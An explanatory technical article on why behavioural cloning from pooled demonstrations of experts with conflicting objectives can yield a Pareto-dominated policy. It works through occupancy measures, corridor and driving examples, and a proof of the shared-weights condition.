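# Why cloning pooled demonstrations from experts with conflicting objectives can produce a Pareto-dominated policy

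## Experts, objectives and behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by imitation. People (or programs) carry out a task while a computer records the situations they meet and what they do in each one. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, to those recordings. Nobody has to write down the task's objective. Engineers train robot arms and self-driving cars this way, and they usually pool recordings from many people because more data tends to give a better policy.

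Cloning can go wrong when the demonstrators are all good at the task but want different things from it. Suppose two competent drivers make the same trip to work every morning. One is in a hurry and takes the main road, which is the quickest route but has the most accidents. The other is cautious and takes the back lanes, which are slow but very safe. A ring road is nearly as quick as the main road and nearly as safe as the lanes, but neither driver uses it because neither will give up even a little of what they care about most. A policy cloned from both sets of recordings takes the main road on some mornings and the lanes on others. Over many trips, it is slower and has more accidents than if it had always taken the ring road. Neither driver made a mistake, and more recordings of the same two people would only show the same two routes.

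The clone is still safer than the hurried driver and quicker than the cautious one, but it is a poor policy because a third option is both safer and quicker than the clone. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, noted that merging two experts' datasets in varying proportions and imitating each blend often gives policies that are not Pareto-optimal, meaning that some other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, proved by constructing an example that the clone can stay dominated however much data it has.

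### The decision problem

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the position, the speed and the surrounding traffic. An action is what the driver does next. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in state x. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it randomises in at least one state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Such a system is called a Markov decision process.

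In the textbook version every step earns a single number, the reward. A multi-objective Markov decision process replaces that number with a vector r(x, a) that has one entry per objective. On a stretch of road, one entry might measure progress and another the distance from other cars. Adding up these vectors over time gives the policy's return vector, its expected total score on each objective:

J(π) = E[ r(x₀, a₀) + γ r(x₁, a₁) + γ² r(x₂, a₂) + … ]

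The E denotes an average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, which keeps the infinite sum finite. If every reward entry lies between 0 and 1, as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues assume, no total can exceed 1/(1−γ).

In the example of the two commuters, the clone is either quick or safe on any single morning. Its return vector is an average over many mornings, and the ring road Pareto-dominates that average rather than the result of each morning.

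### Dominance and weights

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives the standard definitions. One return vector dominates another if every entry is at least as large and at least one is strictly larger. A policy is Pareto-dominated if any other policy the problem allows, recorded or not, has a return vector that dominates its own. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of all policies that are not Pareto-dominated.

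The front usually contains many points, and dominance alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. A weight vector provides a way to choose by assigning each objective a number for its importance and combining the returns into a single score, which is w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ for two objectives. A driver in a hurry, for example, has a large weight on speed. Kim and colleagues model each expert as having her own fixed weight vector and acting optimally for it.

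If all the weights are strictly positive, the best policy under them lies on the Pareto front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher score. This may not hold if a weight is zero. Someone who gives safety no weight has no reason to prefer the safer of two equally quick roads, and may well take the dominated one.

### The shape of the achievable returns

The set of all achievable return vectors has a simple geometry, and the quickest way to see why is through the occupancy measure. This is a table of how often, on average, a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

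μ(x, a) = (1−γ) E[ Σ γᵗ 1{xₜ = x, aₜ = a} ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the policy is in state x and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor (1−γ) makes the table's entries sum to 1. A policy's return vector is a weighted sum of rewards, J(π) = Σ μ(x, a) r(x, a) / (1−γ). For every state x that the policy visits, the table also determines π(a|x), which is μ(x, a) divided by the total for x.

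The entries of an occupancy measure cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must match the arrivals there, whether from the starting distribution or from other states. These conditions are linear, so the occupancy measures of a finite problem (one with finitely many states and actions) form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Return vectors depend linearly on occupancy measures, so they form a convex polytope too. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, make a similar argument for problems with long-run average costs. Li and colleagues prove the discounted version, assuming that a run has some chance of starting in any state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues credit the result to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Every corner of the return polytope is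 the return vector of a deterministic policy.

With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon. If speed is on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, the Pareto front is the upper-right part of the polygon's outline, a chain of straight segments that runs from the safest corner down to the fastest and gets steeper as it goes. To find the best point for a given weight vector, one can take a line perpendicular to the vector and slide it across the polygon in the vector's direction. The last point the line touches is the best one for those weights. This is usually a corner, but if the line is parallel to a segment of the front, all points on that segment tie. Luo and Pappas show that each corner of the front is optimal for some strictly positive weight vector.

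Because the polygon is convex, every point on the straight line between two achievable return vectors is also achievable. For example, an agent can reach the midpoint by tossing a fair coin before setting out to choose which expert's policy to follow for the entire run. The line between two points on the front lies on the front if they are the two ends of one segment. If another corner of the front, such as the ring road, lies between them, the line passes through the inside of the polygon, and policies further out do better on both objectives.

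Neighbouring corners of the front tend to come from very similar policies. Li and colleagues prove that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, these policies choose different actions in only one state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that the exceptions include some familiar test problems, such as grid worlds with whole-number rewards, where several policies can share one return vector. Experts far apart on the front may disagree in many states.

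### Cloning and pooling

Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the early form of the method, in which an induction program learns a control strategy from the logged data of skilled human operators. In the 1992 flight-simulator work they recount, three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. A decision-tree program then built a separate autopilot from each pilot's logs. The researchers kept the data apart because each pilot could fly the same plan differently, for instance by holding a steady altitude with the throttle or with regular adjustments of the elevators.

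The modern version is supervised learning with a statistical objective. Given a dataset of recorded pairs (x, a), behavioural cloning selects the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a|x),

the summed log-probability of the recorded actions. The logarithm drops without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the winning policy has to leave some probability for everything that the experts did. No reward appears in the formula. With enough of one expert's recordings, the result is a copy of that expert. With all the experts' recordings in one heap, and no label for who acted, the result is a single policy for everybody, the pooled clone.

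Few robotics groups today could collect the data they need from one person. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) lists earlier robot datasets including DROID, which has 76,000 demonstrations by human teleoperators, and Open X-Embodiment, which merged data from 21 institutions. *Being-H0.5* (2026) uses about 14,000 hours of robot data from many such collections, covering 30 types of robot. Even a small, carefully controlled dataset may have several operators by design. For its tests on real robots, *RoboDojo* (2026) uses 100 demonstrations per task, collected from four operators to increase the diversity of behaviour and reduce any one operator's bias.

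Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that modern driving datasets also come from many people, who accelerate, brake and interact differently in the same traffic situation, and that this can confuse a model that does not distinguish between them. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark with labels for aggressive, normal and conservative driving, likewise reports substantial variation between drivers under similar conditions.

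Training a separate clone on each expert avoids the confusion but leaves each clone with less data. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared single-operator and pooled training, using a dataset of 3,553 hours of two-armed manipulation across 195 tasks, with an anonymous identifier for each operator. They took a policy already trained on 7,000 hours of robot data and trained it further to fold a T-shirt, using either the recordings of the operator who had contributed most (19.5 hours) or those of all operators. The single-operator policy scored 3.3 out of 5 on average and finished 2 of 10 trials, in a mean time of 369 seconds. The pooled policy scored 3.8 and finished 4 of 10, in 302 seconds. Ten trials each is too few to measure the size of the gap reliably. Still, the single-operator policy began to overfit early,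 as one would expect with scarce data, even though its operator was one of the more proficient. Any remedy for the failures of pooling therefore has to take into account the data each clone loses when experts are separated.

### Conflicting objectives and unequal skill

Two people's demonstrations can differ because they have different objectives or because one of them is less skilled. In the polygon, the policies of experts with conflicting objectives lie at different points on the Pareto front, where neither expert can gain on one objective without losing on another. An unskilled operator's policy lies inside the polygon, and a better operator could improve on it in every objective at once.

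The T-shirt data contain a clear case of unequal skill. The high-volume operator averaged 59 seconds per episode, while another took 205 seconds and produced poorer folds. If speed and fold quality are the objectives, the slower operator is worse on both, so the difference between the two is not a trade-off. The driving dataset in Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, collected from 60 electric cars at driving schools in 30 German cities, makes a similar division explicit by separating the instructors' driving from the learners'.

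*PersonaDrive* (2026) compares driving styles while holding skill roughly constant. Fifteen people each drove their own set of routes three times in a simulator, in random order, under instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. The conservative instructions were to keep a low target speed and yield whenever possible, and the aggressive ones were to drive as fast as possible without crashing, and to tailgate and cut in. Mean speed was 9.8 miles per hour under the conservative instructions, 13.2 under the neutral ones and 17.5 under the aggressive ones. Differences in ability between drivers cannot explain this gap, because the same people produced all three styles. The styles may not all have been Pareto-optimal, however, since a person told to tailgate may take risks that save no time.

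Outside such experiments the causes are harder to separate, and some apparent differences in style reflect neither preference nor skill. Zheng and colleagues found that *StyleDrive*'s labels for clips of slow or nearly stationary cars reflect the scene more than the driver. For example, a car in a traffic jam is slow because of the traffic, not because its driver is cautious. Experts can also use different techniques for the same goal, as the pilots of 1992 did with throttle and elevators.

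Differences in skill and in objectives need opposite treatment, because discarding a clumsy operator's data removes errors, while discarding the cautious driver's removes a legitimate preference. Cloning can correct some lapses of skill by itself. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in which pruning the decision trees removed many spurious actions found in the human logs, so the autopilot flew very smoothly. These actions came from inconsistency or from correcting a moment's inattention. A consistent preference for the back lanes, however, remains in the data no matter how many mornings the recordings cover.

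Kim and colleagues and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues both assume that every expert is optimal for some trade-off, which sets aside differences in skill. Real datasets can rarely confirm this because recordings of states and actions contain no rewards to check it against. The assumption is still useful because, if a pooled clone of such experts is dominated, it rules out the obvious explanation that the demonstrations were bad.

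## What cloning computes from a pooled dataset

Whether a pooled clone is dominated depends on its return vector. With finitely many states and actions and unlimited data, that vector is a weighted average of the experts' return vectors. The clone's return on every objective therefore equals the return from drawing an expert at random before each run, with those weights as probabilities, and letting her act until the end. The proof finds the policy that maximises the likelihood, then computes how often that policy visits each state.

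### The policy that maximises the likelihood

Let n(x, a) be the number of times the pooled data show action a in state x, and n(x) the number of times they show state x at all. Grouping equal samples turns the cloning objective into

Σₓ Σₐ n(x, a) log π(a|x).

A policy for a finite problem can have its own set of probabilities in every state, so each state is a separate problem. The only constraint is that the probabilities there sum to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one recorded action to another must gain nothing, which means that n(x, a)/π(a|x) is the same for all of them. The solution is

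π(a|x) = n(x, a) / n(x).

In each state the experts visited, the clone takes each action as often as the experts collectively took it there. The data do not determine the policy in states that no expert visited.

Now suppose that expert j supplies a share αⱼ of the samples. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues model her samples as independent draws from her occupancy measure μⱼ. Write νⱼ(x) for her visits to state x, the sum of μⱼ(x, a) over all actions, so that μⱼ(x, a) = νⱼ(x) πⱼ(a|x). As the dataset grows, the counts settle down to their expected proportions and the clone becomes

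π(a|x) = Σⱼ αⱼ νⱼ(x) πⱼ(a|x) / Σⱼ αⱼ νⱼ(x).

Cloning a pooled dataset computes the visit-weighted average of the experts' policies. The weight on expert j in state x is the probability that a randomly chosen sample recorded in x came from that expert. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives the formula in this form, with the expert's identity as a hidden variable that the clone averages out because the dataset does not contain it.

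The weights change from state to state. An expert who never enters a state has no influence on the clone there, while one who makes nearly all the visits to it almost entirely determines the clone's behaviour there, even if she supplied only a small part of the whole dataset. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes standard cloning as giving each behaviour a single weight equal to its share of all samples. That share measures the behaviour's overall influence on the training objective, but not the mixture of actions in any particular state.

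### Why the returns average out

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, write the balance of visits and arrivals in a discounted problem as a flow equation:

Σₐ μ(x, a) = (1−γ) ν₀(x) + γ Σ P(x|x′, a′) μ(x′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states x′ and actions a′. Here ν₀(x) is the probability that a run starts in x, and P(x|x′, a′) is the probability of moving to x after taking action a′ in x′. The left side counts visits to x. On the right are the runs that start in x and the arrivals from the step before.

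Every expert's occupancy measure satisfies this equation with the same ν₀ and P. If we multiply expert j's equation by αⱼ and sum over the experts, the starting term is unchanged because the shares sum to 1, so the averaged measure μ̄ = Σⱼ αⱼ μⱼ also satisfies the equation. Dividing μ̄(x, a) by its sum over actions at x gives the visit-weighted average, which is the pooled clone.

One gap remains, since the clone might behave differently when it runs by itself. Let ν̄(x) be the total of μ̄ for state x. Substituting μ̄(x, a) = ν̄(x) π(a|x) into the flow equation gives

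ν̄(x) = (1−γ) ν₀(x) + γ Σ P_π(x|x′) ν̄(x′),

where P_π(x|x′) is the probability that the clone moves from x′ to x in one step. Now replace ν̄ on the right by the whole right-hand side, and repeat. Each round adds one more term to a series: where the clone starts, then γ times where it is after one step, then γ² times where it is after two. The leftover after t rounds carries a factor γᵗ and shrinks to nothing. The series is the definition of the clone's own visits, so the clone's occupancy measure is μ̄. Returns are a linear function of occupancy, and therefore

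J(π) = Σⱼ αⱼ J(πⱼ).

The result predates the interest in pooled robot data. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, take it from a 2008 paper by Syed, Bowling and Schapire, where it converts a "mixed policy", which draws one policy at the start and follows it from then on, into a single stochastic policy of equal value. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) used the same construction for replay buffers, which store data from successive versions of one learning algorithm. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved a more general version that also covers infinite state spaces, many problems without discounting, and experts with memory. For example, a driver who brakes harder because someone cut her up a minute ago is not following a fixed rule from states to actions, but a memoryless policy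 with the same occupancy measure as hers still exists.

An ideal pooled clone therefore scores no lower than the worst expert and no higher than the best on each objective. The work on adversarial ensembles aimed to prevent cloning from succeeding by designing a group of policies for an observer to copy. If the conditions of the averaging result hold, an exact clone earns the group's average score, so no group can defeat it outright.

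### A corridor with two exits

A building has two rooms side by side, with an exit at the far left and another at the far right. A run starts in either room with equal probability. At each step the agent moves one place left or right, and the run ends when it leaves the building. There are three objectives: leaving by the left exit, leaving by the right exit and taking few steps. Since every run ends, the step count needs no discounting.

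Expert A always leaves by the left exit, and expert B always leaves by the right. Both policies are Pareto-optimal. No policy can use the left exit more often than A's, and no policy that always uses it can reach it faster. The same holds for B's policy and the right exit.

A passes through the left room in every run, but through the right room only when she starts there, which is half the time. B does the reverse. With equally many runs from each, the left room has two samples from A for every one from B, so the pooled clone goes left with probability 2/3 in the left room and 1/3 in the right room. From either room, it leaves the building with probability 2/3 and crosses to the other room with probability 1/3. The average number of steps it takes to leave, T, therefore satisfies T = 1 + T/3, which gives T = 1.5.

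| Policy | Goes left in left room | Goes left in right room | Visits to each room per run (left, right) | Average steps | Leaves by left exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | always | always | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Expert B | never | never | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Pooled clone | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Equal-weight average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Nearest exit | always | never | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

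The clone's visits, steps and exits are all midway between the experts'. A policy that always goes to the nearest exit has the same split between the exits and takes a third fewer steps, so it dominates the clone. Whether a dominating policy exists in general depends on the experts' weight vectors. The pooled data contain every move the nearest-exit policy needs, because A moves left from the left room and B moves right from the right room. Cloning does not find this policy because the likelihood depends only on how well a policy matches the recorded frequencies.

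The averages match, but the individual runs differ. Neither expert ever takes more than two steps, but one in nine of the clone's runs lasts three or more because the clone sometimes walks back and forth between the rooms. The average stays at 1.5 steps because two thirds of the clone's runs end after one step, compared with half of the experts'. Laroche and colleagues give a more extreme example, a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Its runs all have the same length, while those of its memoryless equivalent vary randomly in length. They also show that the clone can produce any run that the experts could have produced. As the walks back and forth show, it can also produce runs that neither expert could.

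The average does not have to hold for each starting point. Half of the recorded runs that begin in the left room leave by the left exit, but the clone leaves that way three times in four when it starts there. It makes the opposite error from the right room, and the errors cancel over all runs. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) makes the general point that the clone visits the same states on average as the mixture of policies behind the data, but its future from a given state may be different. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) makes the same distinction for policies trained to reach chosen goals. The difference matters more for these policies because they have to predict what follows a particular state. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) attributes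 the difference to the order of operations, since the clone averages the experts' single steps in each state and then strings them together, whereas the dataset contains an average of whole futures.

In the commuters' example from the previous section, this makes no difference if the main road and the lanes split at one junction and don't meet again before the office. The clone then chooses once and copies one driver for the rest of the trip. If the routes cross, it may switch from copying one driver to copying another where they meet.

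### What the averaging result assumes

The experts and the clone must all start from the same distribution of states. Suppose that A's recordings all began in the left room and B's all began in the right one. The data would then contain only A's move left from the left room and B's move right from the right room, so the pooled clone would always take the nearest exit. From a uniform start it would need one step on average, while each expert needs 1.5. In this example, the different starting rooms make the clone better than the experts' average, but different starts could as easily make it worse. Even with the original data, a clone that always begins in the left room leaves on the left in 75% of runs, rather than the 50% that picking either expert with equal probability would give.

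All the recordings must also share the same dynamics. If one driver's car brakes better than the other's, the two sets of visits satisfy flow equations with different P, and their average may not satisfy either.

The recorded state has to include whatever influences both the expert's choice and what happens next. For example, a driver might listen to the traffic news and take the main road only when it is clear. If the recordings leave out the news, the main road looks fast in her data because she was never on it during a jam. The clone chooses its road without the news, so it sometimes takes the main road during a jam and does worse than she did. Leaving out her memory or mood does little harm, as long as they affect only her actions and not the traffic.

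Finally, the dataset must contain whole runs, with none left out because of how they turned out. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (Hong, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) warns about giving more weight to runs with high returns, because in a random environment some of those runs were merely lucky. Suppose half of a driver's attempts to overtake succeed, and an engineer keeps only the runs in which they did. Overtaking always works in the remaining data, but a clone trained on it overtakes as readily as the driver did and still fails half the time. The paper therefore derives its weights for deterministic environments, where luck doesn't affect a run's return, although it reports that the method can also work in random ones.

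A smaller mismatch comes from discounting. Independent draws from a discounted occupancy measure already reflect the discount, but in ordinary recordings a late step counts as much as an early one. Laroche and colleagues correct for this by weighting a sample from step t by γᵗ, and note that unweighted counts introduce a bias when the data come from a mixture. In the corridor with γ = 0.5, where a second step adds half as much cost as the first, each expert has an average discounted cost of 1.25. The clone fitted to weighted counts also has a cost of 1.25, while the one fitted to unweighted counts has a cost of 1.2. With γ = 0.99, the two clones' costs differ by less than 0.003.

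### Shares of episodes and shares of samples

So far αⱼ has been expert j's share of the samples. This weight is correct when each expert's visits are normalised to sum to 1, as in the discounted setting, where every run has the same total weight. Real episodes end and vary in length, so the weights then depend on what we are averaging.

Suppose the hurried driver takes 20 minutes to reach work, the cautious driver takes 40, and one sample is recorded per minute. If each contributes 100 mornings, the cautious driver supplies two thirds of the samples. But each morning includes only one pass through the junction where the routes split, so the clone takes each route on half of its mornings and averages 30 minutes per trip. For totals per episode, such as travel time or accidents per trip, the clone's average therefore weights each driver by their share of episodes. Averages per minute weight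 each driver by their share of samples, so the clone spends two thirds of its driving time on the cautious driver's route.

If an engineer instead balances the dataset by hours of driving, it contains two hurried mornings for every cautious one. The clone then takes the main road on two mornings out of three, and its average trip falls to just under 27 minutes. The clone has moved towards the hurried driver even though neither driver's behaviour has changed.

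Reweighting the episodes has the same effect as collecting them in different numbers. Hong and colleagues show that if episode i gets weight wᵢ, and so does each of its steps, with the episode weights summing to 1, the data correspond to a new mixture whose return is the average of the individual policies' returns, weighted by wᵢ. To sample single steps for training, they divide wᵢ by the weighted sum of all episode lengths so that the steps' probabilities sum to 1. Their purpose was to shift a mixed dataset towards its better episodes, which makes sense when some demonstrators are simply worse than others. Between two Pareto-optimal experts, however, changing the weights only moves the clone along the straight line joining their return vectors, towards speed or towards safety.

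### Giving experts equal weight in every state

Rescaling the data so that every expert counts equally in each state, however often she visited it, produces the equal-weight average. The averaging result does not apply to this policy. Equal weighting can seem fairer than visit-weighting, which gives an expert less influence than the others in states she rarely visits.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues draw both possibilities in a diagram of the return polytope with two experts on its front. The dot for the average occupancy measure lies on the straight line between the experts, and the dot for the average policy lies further inside the polytope. According to their caption, cloning leads to the first if it optimises the objective at the level of trajectories and to the second if it does so at the level of states. These labels can mislead, because ordinary cloning treats its samples one state at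 a time but still produces the average occupancy measure. Every sample counts once, so an expert who visits a state more often has more weight there. Cloning would produce the average policy only if the samples were deliberately reweighted within each state to count the experts equally. This does not affect their proof that pooling can fail, which uses a problem with only one state, where all experts make the same number of visits and the two averages coincide.

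In the corridor, the equal-weight average goes left or right with probability 1/2 in both rooms. Half of its steps lead back into the building, so its average run length T satisfies T = 1 + T/2, which gives 2 steps. The pooled clone dominates it because both divide their exits evenly but the clone's runs are shorter on average. B visits the left room only in runs that begin there, while A also arrives from the right room. Equal weights therefore give B's moves to the right more influence in the left room than her visits warrant. A's moves to the left likewise get too much influence in the right room, so the agent goes back and forth more often.

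The loss grows with the number of rooms. With ten rooms in a row and a starting room chosen uniformly at random, each expert takes 5.5 steps on average, and so does the pooled clone. The clone goes left from the k-th room with probability (11 − k)/11, so it is more likely to move towards the nearer exit. The equal-weight average of the two experts' policies is a random walk and takes 22 steps on average. Always going to the nearest exit takes an average of 3.

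It takes disagreement in at least two states to fall off the line like this. If two policies differ in a single state x, any mixture of their actions there matches some weighted average of their occupancy measures. Luo and Pappas give the conversion for long-run average costs, for neighbouring corners of the occupancy polytope. To reach the point that puts weight b on policy 1 and 1 − b on policy 2, the agent should take policy 1's action in x with probability

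b ν₁(x) / (b ν₁(x) + (1−b) ν₂(x)).

This is the visit-weighted formula for two experts. If policy 1 visits x three times as often as policy 2, reaching the midpoint requires taking policy 1's action in x three times in four. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin leads instead to the point with weight 1/4 on policy 1, which is still on the line. With two or more disputed states, reaching a given point requires setting the probability separately in each state, and a fair coin in all of them generally matches no single point on the line. Giving extra weight to a rarely recorded expert's whole episodes makes her count for more without causing this problem.

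## When the average of good policies is dominated

The pooled clone earns a weighted average of its experts' returns. This is a problem only if another policy beats that average on every objective, as the ring road did in the commuter example, where neither driver ever took it. A policy can also beat the average using only actions the experts demonstrated.

### A motorway and a school street

Suppose every trip to work includes a stretch of motorway and a street with a school on it, and a driver can go fast or slowly on each. Going fast on the motorway saves 10 minutes and adds 1 unit of risk. Going fast past the school saves 1 minute and adds 10 units of risk. The hurried expert drives fast in both places, which saves 11 minutes and adds 11 units of risk. The cautious expert drives slowly in both, which saves no time and adds no risk. Both are Pareto-optimal, since no other policy saves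 as much time as the first or is as safe as the second.

If each expert supplies half of the recorded trips, the pooled clone drives fast half the time, both on the motorway and past the school. It saves an average of 5.5 minutes per trip for 5.5 units of risk. A driver who goes fast on the motorway and slows down for the school saves 10 minutes for 1 unit of risk, so the clone is 4.5 minutes slower and 4.5 units riskier than that driver. The recordings contain both parts of this better policy, because the hurried expert shows how to drive on the motorway and the cautious one shows how to drive past the school.

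If the state at the school does not include how the car drove on the motorway, the clone chooses its speed there independently of its motorway speed. A quarter of its trips are then fast on the motorway and slow past the school. Another quarter are slow on the motorway and fast past the school, which saves 1 minute but adds 10 units of risk.

Changing the proportions of the dataset does not help. Let p be the hurried expert's share of the trips, so that the clone drives fast with probability p in both places. If it instead drove fast with probability p + ε on the motorway and p − ε past the school, for some small ε > 0, it would save 9ε more minutes (10ε gained on the motorway, ε lost at the school) and take 9ε less risk (ε added on the motorway, 10ε removed at the school). This change is possible for every p strictly between 0 and 1, because the clone is then sometimes slow on the motorway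 and sometimes fast past the school. With p = 0.9, for example, the clone saves 9.9 minutes for 9.9 units of risk, while driving fast on every motorway trip and on 80% of school trips saves 10.8 minutes for 9 units.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a similar example of a speed expert and a safety expert, and describe the clone as driving fast in some states and cautiously in others. That description also fits the policy that dominates the clone here. The clone is dominated because it drives fast equally often in two places where taking the same added risk saves very different amounts of time.

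### Two prices for the same risk

An expert with a fixed weight vector treats one unit of risk as equivalent to a fixed number of minutes. If that number is below 0.1, she should drive fast both on the motorway and past the school. If it is between 0.1 and 10, she should drive fast only on the motorway, and if it is above 10, she should drive slowly on both.

| Policy | Minutes saved | Units of risk | Optimal if a unit of risk is worth |
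|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in both places (hurried expert) | 11 | 11 | 0.1 minutes or less |
| Fast on the motorway only | 10 | 1 | 0.1 to 10 minutes |
| Slow in both places (cautious expert) | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes or more |
| Fast past the school only | 1 | 10 | no price |
| Pooled clone, equal shares | 5.5 | 5.5 | no price |

A policy that randomises between two actions can be optimal only if the actions are equally good, because otherwise always taking the better one would improve it. Randomising on the motorway can be optimal only if a unit of risk is worth exactly 10 minutes, and randomising past the school only if it is worth exactly 0.1 minutes. The clone randomises in both places, but these values differ by a factor of a hundred, so no single value of risk can make it optimal.

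Inconsistent prices also cause waste in ordinary trade. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. The essay argues more generally that if no set of relative values can explain someone's trades, they could have rearranged the trades to end up with more of everything.

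It also notes an exception. A hospital with a fixed budget may have to pass up an option with a very low cost per life saved because its total cost exceeds the budget. The hospital's choices then fit no single price per life, even though they are the best it can make. This problem doesn't arise for the drivers, because a policy can take any action with any probability and so use any fraction of an option.

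### The shared-weights condition

The argument about prices extends to any number of objectives and experts. Take a problem with finitely many states and actions, and count every stochastic policy as available. Suppose that the averaging result holds, so that J(π) = Σⱼ αⱼ J(πⱼ) for the pooled clone π, with every share αⱼ above zero. Then:

*The pooled clone is Pareto-optimal if and only if there is one strictly positive weight vector for which every pooled expert is optimal.*

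To prove the "if" part, suppose that such a vector w exists. Scoring each step by w·r(x, a), the weighted sum of its rewards, gives an ordinary problem with a single objective. An action is optimal in a state if the best possible score from that state is still achievable after taking it, and a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only optimal actions in the states it visits. The experts are all optimal for w, so they took only optimal actions. The clone takes only actions that some expert took in the same state, so it visits only states that the experts visited. It is therefore also optimal for w and, because w is strictly positive, Pareto-optimal.

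Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use the same reasoning for two deterministic policies at the ends of a segment of the front. Any choice between the two policies' actions, made separately in each state, remains optimal, so the proportions in which the clone mixes the actions do not matter. If the experts share weights, an average that counts every visiting expert equally in each state is therefore also optimal, although it can fall below the line between the experts when their weights differ. This half of the proof does not use the averaging result, so pooling is also safe when the experts start their runs in different states.

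For the "only if" part, suppose that the clone is Pareto-optimal. The clone usually lies between corners of the front, so the earlier fact about corners is not enough. We need a strictly positive weight vector for every point on the front. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that one exists. The paper is about games between several agents, but this is a classical fact about polytopes.

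Let v be the clone's return vector, c₁, …, c_L the corners of the return polytope, and c₁ − v, …, c_L − v the moves from v to each corner. If some sum of non-negative multiples of these moves gave a gain on at least one objective and a loss on none, a scaled-down version of that sum would lead from v to a point inside the polytope that dominates v. Since v is Pareto-optimal, no such sum exists. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, there is then a weight vector w, with every entry at least 1, for which none of the moves increases the score. Every achievable return vector is an average of corners, so no policy scores higher than the clone under w.

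The clone's score under w is Σⱼ αⱼ w·J(πⱼ), a weighted average of the experts' scores. It is also the highest score any policy can reach, and the average can equal that maximum only if every expert reaches it. Every expert is therefore optimal for w, which completes the proof.

The condition depends only on whether a single weight vector could explain all the experts' behaviour. None of them needs to have that vector in mind, and their real priorities may differ widely.

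### What the condition assumes

The weights must all be strictly positive. If the driving problem had a third objective that every policy achieves on every trip, such as reaching the office, both drivers would be optimal under a weight vector that counts only this objective. The clone would still take 4.5 minutes longer and carry 4.5 more units of risk than necessary.

Finiteness matters because it gives the set of returns flat faces. Lin and colleagues use the unit disk to show what can go wrong when the set is round. Its rightmost point, (1, 0), is Pareto-optimal because every other point has a smaller first entry. But the outline is vertical there, so a small loss on the first objective allows a disproportionately large gain on the second, and the point maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives only if the second has zero weight. Cloning two experts who both have this return vector would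 therefore produce an undominated policy, even though no strictly positive weights make the experts optimal.

The set of available policies must also include stochastic ones. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that the Pareto-optimal policies are then exactly those that are optimal for some strictly positive weight vector. If only deterministic policies are allowed, a policy can be Pareto-optimal without being optimal for any weights. For example, consider one state with three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.45), where one expert always takes the first action and another always takes the second. No weights make both experts optimal. Their actions tie only when the objectives have equal weight, and the third action then beats both because its values add up to 1.05 instead of 1. Pooling the experts equally earns (0.5, 0.5), which no single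 action dominates because each earns less than 0.5 on one objective. But a stochastic policy that takes the third action 90% of the time and the second action 10% of the time dominates the pool, earning (0.54, 0.505).

### Pools that do no harm

Suppose the hurried expert's trips are pooled with those of a driver who slows down only for the school. Both drivers are optimal if a unit of risk is worth 0.1 minutes, because the hurried expert then scores 11 − 1.1 = 9.9 and the other driver 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. A policy cloned from an equal pool always drives fast on the motorway and drives fast past the school half the time. It saves 10.5 minutes for 6 units of risk, and no policy does better on both. Driving fast on the motorway saves at most 10 minutes, so any further saving must come from driving fast past the school, which adds 10 units of risk per minute saved.

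The hurried driver might consider a unit of risk as bad as a hundredth of a minute of delay, and the other driver might consider it as bad as 5 minutes. Neither would then choose the clone's compromise for herself, but the compromise is not dominated.

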